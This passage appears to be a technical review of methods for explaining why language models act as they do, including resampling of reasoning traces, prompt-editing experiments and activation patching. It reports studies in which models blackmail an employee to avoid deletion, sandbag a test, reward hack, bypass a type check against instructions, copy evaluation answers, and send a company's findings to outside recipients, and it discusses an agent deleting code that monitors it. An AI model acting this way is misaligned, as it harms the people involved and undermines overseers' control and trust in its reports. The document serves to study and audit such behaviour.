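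Without the filter in step 3, a sentence that the model would nearly always write would seem unimportant, because most of the replacements would repeat it. But the filter leaves few continuations for estimating the importance of such a sentence, so the estimate is less precise.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had more influence by this measure than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

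Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for influential sentences. They identified 16 attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and checked whether sentences that receive more attention from these heads also have a larger effect on later sentences in the resampling data. The rank correlation averaged 0.22. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. These changes correlated with the resampled effects at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

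The paper calls the correlations between resampling and blocking attention substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct ones. The higher correlation for nearby sentences supports this explanation. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so blocking attention is a poor substitute for resampling. Running the resampling twice and correlating the results would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

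### The reasons a model gives for blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a test scenario in which models blackmail an employee over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. The study collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. Some traces contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

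Removing such a statement once may not be enough, because the model can write the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the reasoning, and count how many removals this takes. They compute the statement's importance using only the runs where nothing similar appears later.

Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, fewer than any other category of sentence. Eliminating them produced a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of two to four percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail had been equally likely. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown roughly equal importance for all categories, so removing sentences repeatedly changed the result.

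This is good evidence that these models don't need to write that they want to survive in order to blackmail someone. Macar and colleagues also say that it challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour. The evidence for that is weaker because the prompt still contains the scenario, including whatever threatens the model. The threat might lead the model to plan blackmail without writing anything about survival. To test this, an investigator would have to remove the threat from the prompt rather than statements about survival from the reasoning.

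### Edits that the model would not write

An investigator could write a replacement sentence by hand instead of resampling, as several earlier studies did. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other runs changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases reducing the rate to zero. Macar and colleagues found these sentences by having the model write many candidates and keeping those that expressed the intended idea.

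A handwritten sentence often clashes with the reasoning around it, and the model ignores or overrides it. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own sentences. Someone who tried only handwritten doubts could wrongly conclude that doubts make no difference to the model's decision.

A model that receives the same text computes the same probabilities whoever wrote it, so the advantage of the model's own sentences must come from their content and how well they fit the surrounding text. These sentences may also contain more than the investigator intended. A model that expresses doubt at that point may suggest an alternative to blackmail in the same sentence, and the measured effect then includes the effect of that suggestion. Handwritten text is still the right test for a developer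 who wants to know whether inserting a standard warning would prevent blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning from one prompt to another, a method they compare to activation patching. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its opening sentences after the same question with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

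The hint therefore worked through many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. In reasoning like this, each sentence may have little effect on its own, even though the hint changed the answer.

### Scores for a single piece of reasoning

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for explaining the particular text a model wrote, whereas resampling describes the range of texts it might have written. AttriCoT splits the prompt, reasoning and answer into units. It leaves out each unit in turn, measures the change in the average log-probability per token of each later unit, and fits a linear model to these changes. This gives a score for how much each unit influenced every later one.

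In the default version, the linear model adds nothing if its optional penalty is off. The one measurement from removing a unit determines that unit's weight, so the weight equals the unit's leave-one-out score. A larger version also removes random pairs of units, which gives the linear model more measurements to average.

AttriCoT keeps the later text after each removal, so it measures direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. This makes AttriCoT better for showing what the call depended on given the rest of the text, and resampling better for finding where the agent might have acted differently.

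Wei and colleagues report that AttriCoT is more faithful than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, with maximum gains of 15% to 30% on school mathematics problems, depending on the model. They measured faithfulness with perturbation curves, which resemble the deletion curves from the previous section and so probably favour a method that scores units by removing them.

### How to investigate a worrying action

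Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting code that monitors the agent's actions. The agent may have been trying to speed up the program or to escape oversight. To find out which, the 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* proposes that an investigator first read the model's reasoning to collect hypotheses, then test them by editing the prompt or the environment, and with other methods where they help. Since nobody knows the true reason, the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments. This work is now also called model forensics.

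The paper includes six environments in which models do something worrying. In one, the open model Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts in a coding task. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately does badly on a variant of a mathematics test after reading documentation of what would happen if it scored too well. According to a companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, R1 often took the documentation as an instruction to underperform. The paper also covers reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It finds that frontier models do this strategically and weaker models don't.

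Aditya and Gerson describe a related investigation in more detail. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files include a legal review showing that the company's main client uses the product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. The agent adds a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs. Aditya and Gerson call this whistleblowing, and use another model to count the runs in which it happens.

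The researchers first checked that the agent was responding to the surveillance. When they replaced the surveillance with routine business matters, the whistleblowing disappeared. They also compared runs in which the agent remarked that it might be in a test with runs in which it didn't. The whistleblowing rates were nearly identical, and they excluded the runs with such remarks from the analysis.

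The agent's reasoning suggested several motives: a legal duty to disclose, protecting the investors, protecting the company, ethical concern, and a belief that its instructions called for disclosure. The agent also mentioned that nobody regularly checked the logs. Aditya and Gerson call this an enabling factor, because it might lead the agent to act on a concern but wouldn't create one. They then edited the files to weaken the motives one at a time and in combination.

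| Change to the files | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Company protection | Almost no change |
| Legal concerns, investor protection or risk mitigation, each alone | About 55% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several major factors together | About 3% |

If the combination consisted of the ethical content and the three weaker factors, their separate drops of about 30, 10, 10 and 10 points would nearly add up to the total of 62. But testing factors separately can also miss a factor's effect. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original version and lowered the rate noticeably only after several stronger factors were removed.

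Aditya and Gerson also changed who would receive the email. The agent disclosed the problem to the board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. Aditya and Gerson argue that a purely ethical motive would produce more uniform rates, and that the recipient's financial stake matters. This is plausible, but changing the recipient changes more than the stake. A company has different duties towards its board and its landlord, and an agent that cared only about the surveillance might still consider the board the proper place to raise it.

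The edit to the ethical content has a similar problem. Human rights abuses are also the reason the company would be a risky investment, and the agent's reasoning often mentions both together. Removing the abuses may therefore weaken the concern for investors too, so the 30-point drop may not be due to ethics alone. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it is generally hard to know what an edit changes.

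When asked to justify its tool calls, the agent endorsed many motives at once. Ethical concern had the largest measured effect but wasn't the motive it cited most often. The result doesn't carry over to every model, since DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle. A reader commenting on *Why did my model do that*, a post about this kind of work, makes the same point about OpenAI's o3 and advises against extrapolating between models.

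### Testing explanations on everyday behaviour

A careful investigation takes a person a long time, and people tend to choose dramatic cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the process and applied it mainly to real conversations between users and chatbots. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt, and an investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The investigator then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways, and CHIVE collects another 30 responses after each edit. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using the same yes-or-no question throughout.

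In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explains code that contains a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number by `max` and adds `min`, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gives the range as if `max` were the upper limit. Renaming the inputs to `a` and `b` reduces this to 1 of 30. Changing only one of the names also makes the error rare.

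| Names of the two inputs | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |

Replacing `max` alone lowers the error rate by 70 points and replacing `min` alone lowers it by 80, but replacing both lowers it by only 84, as expected when an action needs both spans. If we treat `a`, `b` and `offset` as equally neutral, the interaction formula gives 0.87 − 0.07 − 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.66. The investigator also ruled out the rest of the program as the cause, because Gemma made the mistake even more often (93%) when it saw only the function.

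Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether information from a model's internal states helps explain its behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. In some tests, it could also use a tool for reading internal states, such as an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about them), a natural-language autoencoder (which describes them in words) or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks them down into features with short labels).

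The scores below are for edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour a higher probability of doing so than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
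| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 3 of 479 cases (0.6%).

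In one example, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma passes the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", to a tool, although the user never mentioned him. The name appears in the prompt only as the default setting of another tool, and changing that default stops the behaviour. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with one itself. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had identified the default setting and got the answer right.

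These results apply only to tools that read internal states. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because it would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast, and they didn't test gradient methods. The behaviours also had causes that an edit to the prompt could isolate. The tools might be more useful where no such edit exists, but their failure on the simpler cases is a reason to doubt this.

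They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on. The score from the transcript alone was 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the earlier test, and the tools again added nothing. They think the written reasoning plausibly explains the higher score. However, the two tests used different behaviours and edits, so the new ones may have been easier to predict. A better comparison would give all the predictors the same questions and hide the reasoning from half of them.

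A model's written reasoning can be wrong about why it made a choice. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and explained that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson is a fascist dictator, but the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him in 27 of the 30, so it didn't reveal the cause. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model gave the peaceful description in only 3 responses, which suggests that its knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request.

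Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The training worked, but a different model that received the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. Apparently, the models had learned general facts about how they behave and had no special access to their own reasons. Models trained instead to explain their behaviour in free text gave explanations that helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

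### From cause to motive

When faced with deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of one experiment. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Blackmail fell to 18%. (Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so these figures describe an older model.)

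The instruction clearly had a large effect, but the result doesn't show what the model's motive was. The post treats it as a sign that harmless-looking parts of a prompt can push a model towards drastic action. But the instruction draws attention to a threat to the model's goals, so it might equally have activated a self-preservation motive. In *Thought Branches*, self-preservation statements had a negligible effect, which counts against this explanation, though those experiments used other models.

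People usually explain a deliberate action by the beliefs and desires behind it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the relevant psychology, follows the psychologist Malle in separating these reasons from the background that produced them and from the conditions that made the action possible. Removing any of these can stop the action. For example, taking away the refund tool would stop the agent from issuing refunds, but the tool is not its motive for issuing them.

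Even when the edited text bears on a motive, the result may fit several motives. Removing the memory of praised refunds makes the refund less likely whether the agent wants praise, follows precedent, or takes the memory as a sign of what the shop wants. We can tell these motives apart with further edits. If the memory records the refunds but no praise, an agent that wants praise should issue fewer refunds, while one that follows precedent should keep issuing them. If the policy says the shop dislikes unrequested refunds, an agent that was trying to do what the shop wants should stop.

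In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a code library and then commit a file. The library already had many type errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It often wrote in its reasoning that fixing them would be a lot of work.

Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. It never answered that another agent in the same position should leave the errors alone, as we would sometimes expect if it had misunderstood the task. These results fit an inclination to avoid work better than a misunderstanding. They don't completely rule out other explanations, such as a worry that changing a lot of code would break something, which would also grow with the number of errors.

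It is harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. The investigators let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, reasoning that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review more often after cheating. Kimi didn't, but they treat this as weak evidence that it was unaware, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it.

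Some harmless explanations in the literature deserve the same scrutiny. In another test, Kimi copied answers from the data used to check its work. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. But a model that has to report on itself may infer that somebody could read the report, so a model that cheated knowingly and wanted to avoid detection might have stopped too. Repeating the test with a note that nobody would read could help separate the two explanations.

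Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unclear concepts and weak causal experiments have led many studies to overinterpret behaviour as deception and other kinds of misalignment. The same weaknesses can also lead investigators to excuse a model too easily. As Karvonen and colleagues point out in their summary of CHIVE, the claim that a model thought it had permission is partly causal, because it is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that belief. They advise treating such claims as only suggestive when they come from tools that read internal states, and testing them with an intervention where possible.

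A more basic objection is that a language model may have no stable motives to find. Everything it does depends on its context, and small changes to a prompt can reverse its behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that one part of a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. If the model has no stable motives, an explanation such as "the model wanted praise" could describe its behaviour on one prompt without helping to predict its behaviour on the next.

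The post answers this objection by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many contexts. Investigators can then test the objection. If "avoids effort" predicts what Kimi does in new tasks with different amounts of work, it is a useful description whatever happens inside the network. The investigators have found a cause but no motive if it predicts nothing beyond the original prompt. Dependence on context is not a problem in itself under this definition, since people's behaviour also depends on their circumstances.

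The definition is less helpful for questions of knowledge and intent. A simple description may predict when a model takes shortcuts without showing whether it knew they were wrong, yet *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines misalignment by that knowledge. The description may also have to include conditions that nobody thought to test. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles and is very hard to stop with instructions, but it mostly stopped cheating when investigators had it play against a human.

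## One experiment that combines all three methods

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses all three methods to trace the effect of one sentence in a prompt. It compares prompts with and without the sentence, uses integrated gradients to find internal positions that seem to carry the sentence's influence, and then tests those positions with activation patching.

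The experiment used Scruples, a collection of real-life moral dilemmas, each with a community's verdict on whether its author was in the wrong. Every prompt gives a dilemma and then asks for a verdict. In half of the prompts, the user adds a suggestion just before the final question: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The models were Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

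The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. It may have changed more verdicts than are reflected in these drops, because it was right whenever the community blamed the author and so could have corrected some errors while causing others.

Few of the responses mentioned the user's suggestion. Among 500 responses from each model, Im and colleagues found at least 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that did. They searched for words such as "user" and "suggest" and read the matches, so they may have missed some.

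### Fixing the response

For each anecdote, the researchers generated one response with the suggestion and one without it. They then ran the model on each recorded response under both prompts and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. Suppose that after the words "the author felt", the model gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.30 without the suggestion and 0.20 with it. The response so far is identical in both runs, so the suggestion must account for the difference. Comparing two newly generated responses wouldn't show this, because a model's wording varies even when the prompt stays the same.

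This is context ablation with a more detailed measure than the action score, which covers only the recorded tokens. At each position, Im and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the token probabilities under the two prompts. They include the recorded token and the 64 most likely tokens under each prompt. Together, these tokens have at least about 99.3% of the probability at 90% of positions.

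Because the response is fixed, the comparison measures only the suggestion's direct effect, not its effect through the earlier reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both effects for hints that the written reasoning didn't mention. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured the effect through the reasoning by placing the reasoning written with the hint after a prompt that lacked it. With a hint from a professor, the two effects on the hinted answer were often similar in size, though their relative size varied between models and tasks.

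Holding the response fixed shows how the suggestion changes the probability of each next word, but not how those changes accumulate as the model writes. Macar and colleagues found that unmentioned hints worked mainly through this accumulation, so the comparison could miss the cause of much of the 9.8-point drop in DeepSeek's accuracy. To check, one could take the two prompts and two responses from the same runs and compare the probability of each verdict in all four combinations. This would separate the suggestion's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the response.

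### Training a module to imitate the suggestion

The next step was to find which internal states produce these differences. Ordinary patching is awkward here because the two prompts differ in length. Im and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, which they call an edit module. After a layer near the middle of the model, it reads the state $h_j$ at each position $j$ and adds an edit $z_j$:

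$$h'_j = h_j + z_j.$$

Training adjusts the module until the edited model's next-token probabilities resemble those under the other prompt. It learns both to add the suggestion's effect and to remove it. If $D$ is the average KL divergence between the two prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ is what remains after the edits, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{D}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the edits reproduce the other prompt's probabilities exactly, and a negative recovery means they make the match worse. The module recovered 47.8% on DeepSeek, so even the complete set of edits leaves more than half of the difference unexplained on that model.

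Im and colleagues also trained a version to match the other prompt's internal states instead of its output. It matched those states better but recovered only 20.4% of the output difference on DeepSeek, and recovery could be negative on Gemma. They conclude that resembling the right states is not enough to reproduce the behaviour. However, the comparison was slightly uneven because this version edited only the question and the response, while the other could edit any position.

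Because of that freedom, the module may produce the right words through a mechanism that the original model never uses. The suggestion comes after the anecdote, so the original model's states for the anecdote are the same with or without the suggestion, but the module can edit those states.

### Scoring the edits and removing them

The module makes an edit at every token of the prompt and response, and most of these edits probably matter little. To rank them, Im and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the edits rather than to the prompt's embeddings. The path runs in 16 steps from no edits to the full edits, and the scores divide the resulting reduction in KL divergence among the edits. A positive score means that an edit moved the predictions towards those under the other prompt.

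An all-zero edit, unlike an all-zero embedding, is a realistic baseline because it leaves the model unmodified and reading an ordinary prompt. The points between that baseline and the full edit are still artificial, and 16 steps is again on the low side.

To check the scores, the researchers took the five edits with the largest absolute scores from each response, plus five at random. They set one edit to zero at a time, reran the later layers and measured the change in KL divergence. The table shows the median rank correlation between these changes and three ways of ranking the edits.

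| Ranking | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients did best, but the choice of edits helped it. That choice guaranteed that five of the ten edits had extreme scores, but it did not ensure a similar spread in their sizes. RelP's poor result is only weak evidence about the published method, because the version tested used ordinary gradients for attention instead of RelP's own rule.

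Combining top-ranked edits with random ones also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If all five top scores were positive and those edits always had larger effects than the random ones, the rank correlation would average about 0.76 even if the order within each group were pure chance. The reported medians are below 0.76, so they don't show that integrated gradients can put the influential edits in the right order. When Im and colleagues included every edit in ten responses from each model, the correlation was lower. They suspect this is mainly because most edits have low scores, which noise can easily reorder.

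Separating influential edits from ordinary ones may be enough for drawing up a shortlist. Removing a single edit then shows which later words depend on it, which the scores don't show. In one anecdote, the author complains about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. At an indentation in Gemma's response, the module's edit imitates removing the suggestion. With this edit in place, the model is more likely to write that the author was reacting to the attendants' poor "behavior" or "handling" instead of poor "service", and that the author felt "pressured" or "unfairly" treated instead of "dismissed". The wording becomes more sympathetic to the author, as one would expect without the suggestion.

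Removing one edit is leave-one-out applied to edits, so it can miss edits that duplicate each other.

### Which positions scored highly

Im and colleagues collected the top 5% of scores in each response and its prompt, again ignoring sign, and listed the ten kinds of token that appeared there most often. The next table shows how often some of those tokens reached the top 5%. A dash means the token wasn't among that model's ten most frequent.

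| Token | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| "author" | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Indentation of four spaces | 29.5% | – |
| Blank line | 23.1% | – |
| Full stop | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Comma | – | 4.3% |

They conclude that the suggestion's influence may pass through the question and through "filler" tokens, meaning whitespace and punctuation, more than through words that carry the reasoning. The table supports this for Gemma's whitespace but not for punctuation. Full stops are in the top 5% of scores about as often as the average token, and DeepSeek's commas slightly less often, so these marks are on the list because they are common.

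### Patching the original model

All the scores so far describe the trained module. To test the original model, Im and colleagues replaced its states at the question and filler positions with its states from the other prompt. They matched response positions by their place in the response. Filler meant line breaks and indentation for Gemma, and punctuation and line breaks (including the prompt's final line break) for DeepSeek.

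On Gemma, patching only the filler tokens recovered 11.4% of the difference, and patching the question as well raised this to 16.2%. On DeepSeek, patching only the question recovered 11.3%, and patching the filler tokens as well raised this to 19.3%. These patches recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the module plays no part in the measurement. But the module's scores were used to choose which positions to patch, since patching alone would not have indicated which of the many possible groups to try. The result for DeepSeek's filler tokens is more surprising, because DeepSeek's punctuation had unremarkable scores. The prompt's final line break might account for some of the effect, since it comes after both the suggestion and the question. Patching that line break separately would show how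 much it contributes.

Im and colleagues call the recovered part substantial, which seems generous because more than 80% of the difference remains on both models. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the distance between two sets of probabilities when they are close. If the patches moved every prediction by the same fraction, a recovery of 16.2% would mean moving it only about 8% of the way, and 19.3% about 10%. If they corrected some predictions completely and left the rest alone, the percentages would need no such adjustment.

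These patches probably can't reach part of the remainder, because when the suggestion is in the prompt, later layers at the unpatched positions can still attend to it directly. The influence may also be spread thinly over many ordinary words in the response.

Recovery is also a poor measure of changes in the verdict, because it averages over every token of a long response. In DeepSeek's response to the airline anecdote, patching had the largest effect on "Okay", raising its probability by up to 25.6 percentage points, and "Hmm", lowering its probability by up to 23.7. Neither word bears on who was in the wrong. Patching also moved about 15 points from "B" to "A", presumably the letters for the two verdicts. The shift between verdicts is what matters to an auditor, so the best summary would be the share of verdicts that patching reverses.

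### Why whitespace might matter

Earlier work makes it plausible that a model stores information at tokens with little meaning of their own. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), a small model was given stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and then predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Patching only the commas after these statements reduced the logit difference by 37%, compared with 38% for the words before the commas. Full stops became more important as the researchers inserted irrelevant text between the statements and the prediction. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) showed that much larger models can carry out intermediate steps of a calculation over rows of meaningless dots.

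The effect doesn't appear in every model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set internal states to zero in three older models that they had trained on logic puzzles. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's layers. They didn't test whitespace, so their result doesn't contradict the newer one for Gemma.

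At least part of that result also has a simpler explanation. The state at each position produces the prediction for the next token. After an indentation or a line break, the model is about to begin a new point and could continue in many ways, so a suggestion can change the next word more than it can in the middle of a phrase. Patching the state there would recover a lot of the difference even if the model stored nothing at that position for later use. Random tokens don't control for this, because many of them come before words that are easy to predict.

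The airline example suggests this explanation is incomplete, since a single edit at an indentation changed several words of the response. But that is only one example, and the edit came from the module. A better test would patch the filler tokens and exclude the token immediately after each one from the measurement. If most of the recovery remained, that would be much stronger evidence that the model carries the suggestion's influence through whitespace.

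Even then, the user's suggestion, not the whitespace, would be the cause of the verdict in the sense that matters to most auditors. The researchers knew this from the start because they had added the suggestion. The internal methods give evidence of where its influence passes, but they don't settle the doubts that the CHIVE experiments raised about using internal explanations to predict the effects of new edits.

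It is also unclear what information the patched states carry. Im and colleagues hypothesise that they represent the suggestion, but they might represent a less favourable view of the anecdote's author, which the suggestion produced and a harsher anecdote could also produce. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it used the same suggestion every time. Adding a second suggestion, that the author was in the right, would help, because both prompts would then contain a user's opinion and differ only in its content. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one setting and one intervention. Both models are small, and neither had to use tools or act over several steps, so whitespace may not be as important in an agent's records as it was in these responses.

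## Computation, sampling and access

A method that works well on short prompts may need too much computation to explain an agent's actions, because the agent's record can be far longer than the prompts in the experiment on the user's suggestion, and an auditor may have many actions to explain. A method that needs access to the model's weights may also be unusable, because many agents run on models whose weights are not public.

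### Counting token evaluations

Suppose the refund agent's record has 40 spans of 500 tokens each, and the refund call has 100 tokens. Scoring the call once with the whole prefix then requires processing 20,100 tokens. We can compare methods by their token evaluations, the number of times the model processes one token. Each token evaluation takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations in a model with $P$ parameters, leaving out the attention operations whose number grows with the square of the text's length. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the same approximation. The table counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

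| Method | Calculation | Token evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain, with stored computations | 20,000 + 40 × 100 | 24,000 |
| Gradient saliency | 20,100 + 2 × 20,100 | 60,300 |
| Attribution patching | 2 × 20,100 + 2 × 20,100 | 80,400 |
| Leave-one-out, reusing the text before each deletion | 20,100 + 500 × (39 + 38 + … + 0) + 40 × 100 | 414,100 |
| ContextCite, 64 random half-removals | 64 × (10,000 + 100) | 646,400 |
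| Leave-one-out, no reuse | 40 × (19,500 + 100) | 784,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 16 × 60,300 | 964,800 |
| Activation patching, 40 spans at 32 layers | 40 × 32 × 20,100 | 25,728,000 |

Prefix gain takes so little because each position depends only on earlier ones. The model can read the record once, store the attention vectors for every position, and score the call after each span without rereading anything. Leave-one-out can reuse only the text before the deleted span, since everything after it may change. That saves about half the work. (The figure without reuse leaves out the original run, which adds 20,100.)

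Doubling the number of spans from 40 to 80 doubles the computation for prefix gain, to 48,000 token evaluations, and quadruples it for leave-one-out without reuse, to about 3.2 million. The 64 half-removals take 1.3 million, fewer than the 1.6 million for leave-one-out with reuse, but they are enough for 80 spans only if few of the spans matter.

The figure for activation patching is an upper limit. A patch doesn't affect lower layers or earlier positions, so software that reuses their activations needs about 6.4 million token evaluations. Patching every position separately would take 640,000 runs and, without reuse, nearly 13 billion token evaluations. Attribution patching estimates all of those effects with 80,400 token evaluations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a limited number of exact patches to correct such estimates.

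The amount of computation integrated gradients needs depends on the number of steps. Using 300 steps, the top of Sundararajan and colleagues' usual range, would require 18 million token evaluations.

### Measured times and memory

Liu and colleagues timed four methods on A3Bench, using A100 graphics processors. The table gives the average number of seconds per question.

| Method | Passes | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
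|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with the question | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Prefix gain | 41 forward | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 41 forward | 9.6 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| ContextCite | 64 forward | 9.9 | 16.0 | 11.2 |

In the benchmark, prefix gain took 55% to 64% as long as leave-one-out. In the invented case, it would take about 3% as long with stored computations and 53% if the model read every prefix from the beginning. This suggests that the model reread each prefix in the benchmark. Prefix gain with stored computations might have been the fastest of the four methods, so these results don't show that gradients are inherently faster than context ablation.

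The gradient method also saved less time than expected from its number of passes. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the method needs the equivalent of four forward passes, about a tenth of leave-one-out's 41, but it was only about 4.5 times as fast.

On long records, memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. If the software runs only a forward pass, it can discard most of a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses those results again, starting from the last layer, so the software must either store them for every layer and position or recompute them.

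Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers, each of which produces a state of 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, storing these states for 20,100 tokens takes 80 × 8,192 × 20,100 × 2 bytes, or about 26 GB. The backward pass also needs several other long vectors from each layer, and the model's weights already take about 140 GB. When Qian and colleagues used gradient saliency with this model, it ran out of memory on their long records.

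A common way to save memory is to store only some of the states and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, which would raise saliency from 60,300 token evaluations to about 80,400. Integrated gradients needs no more memory than saliency if its steps run one after another.

### How many runs are enough

Scoring a recorded action involves no random sampling, so one run per version of the prefix is enough. (Rounding can change the score slightly. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel saw small differences between runs with and without stored computations.) Resampling gives a rate instead, and the rate has a sampling error. If the action occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ under two versions of the prefix, and we run each version $n$ times, the standard error of the difference is

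$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 30 runs per version and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is $\sqrt{0.5/30} = 0.129$, or about 13 percentage points. A fall in refunds from 60% to 40% would be only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. Karvonen and colleagues used a 30-point threshold in their tests, which was sensible for 30 responses per prompt because two standard errors are at most about 26 points.

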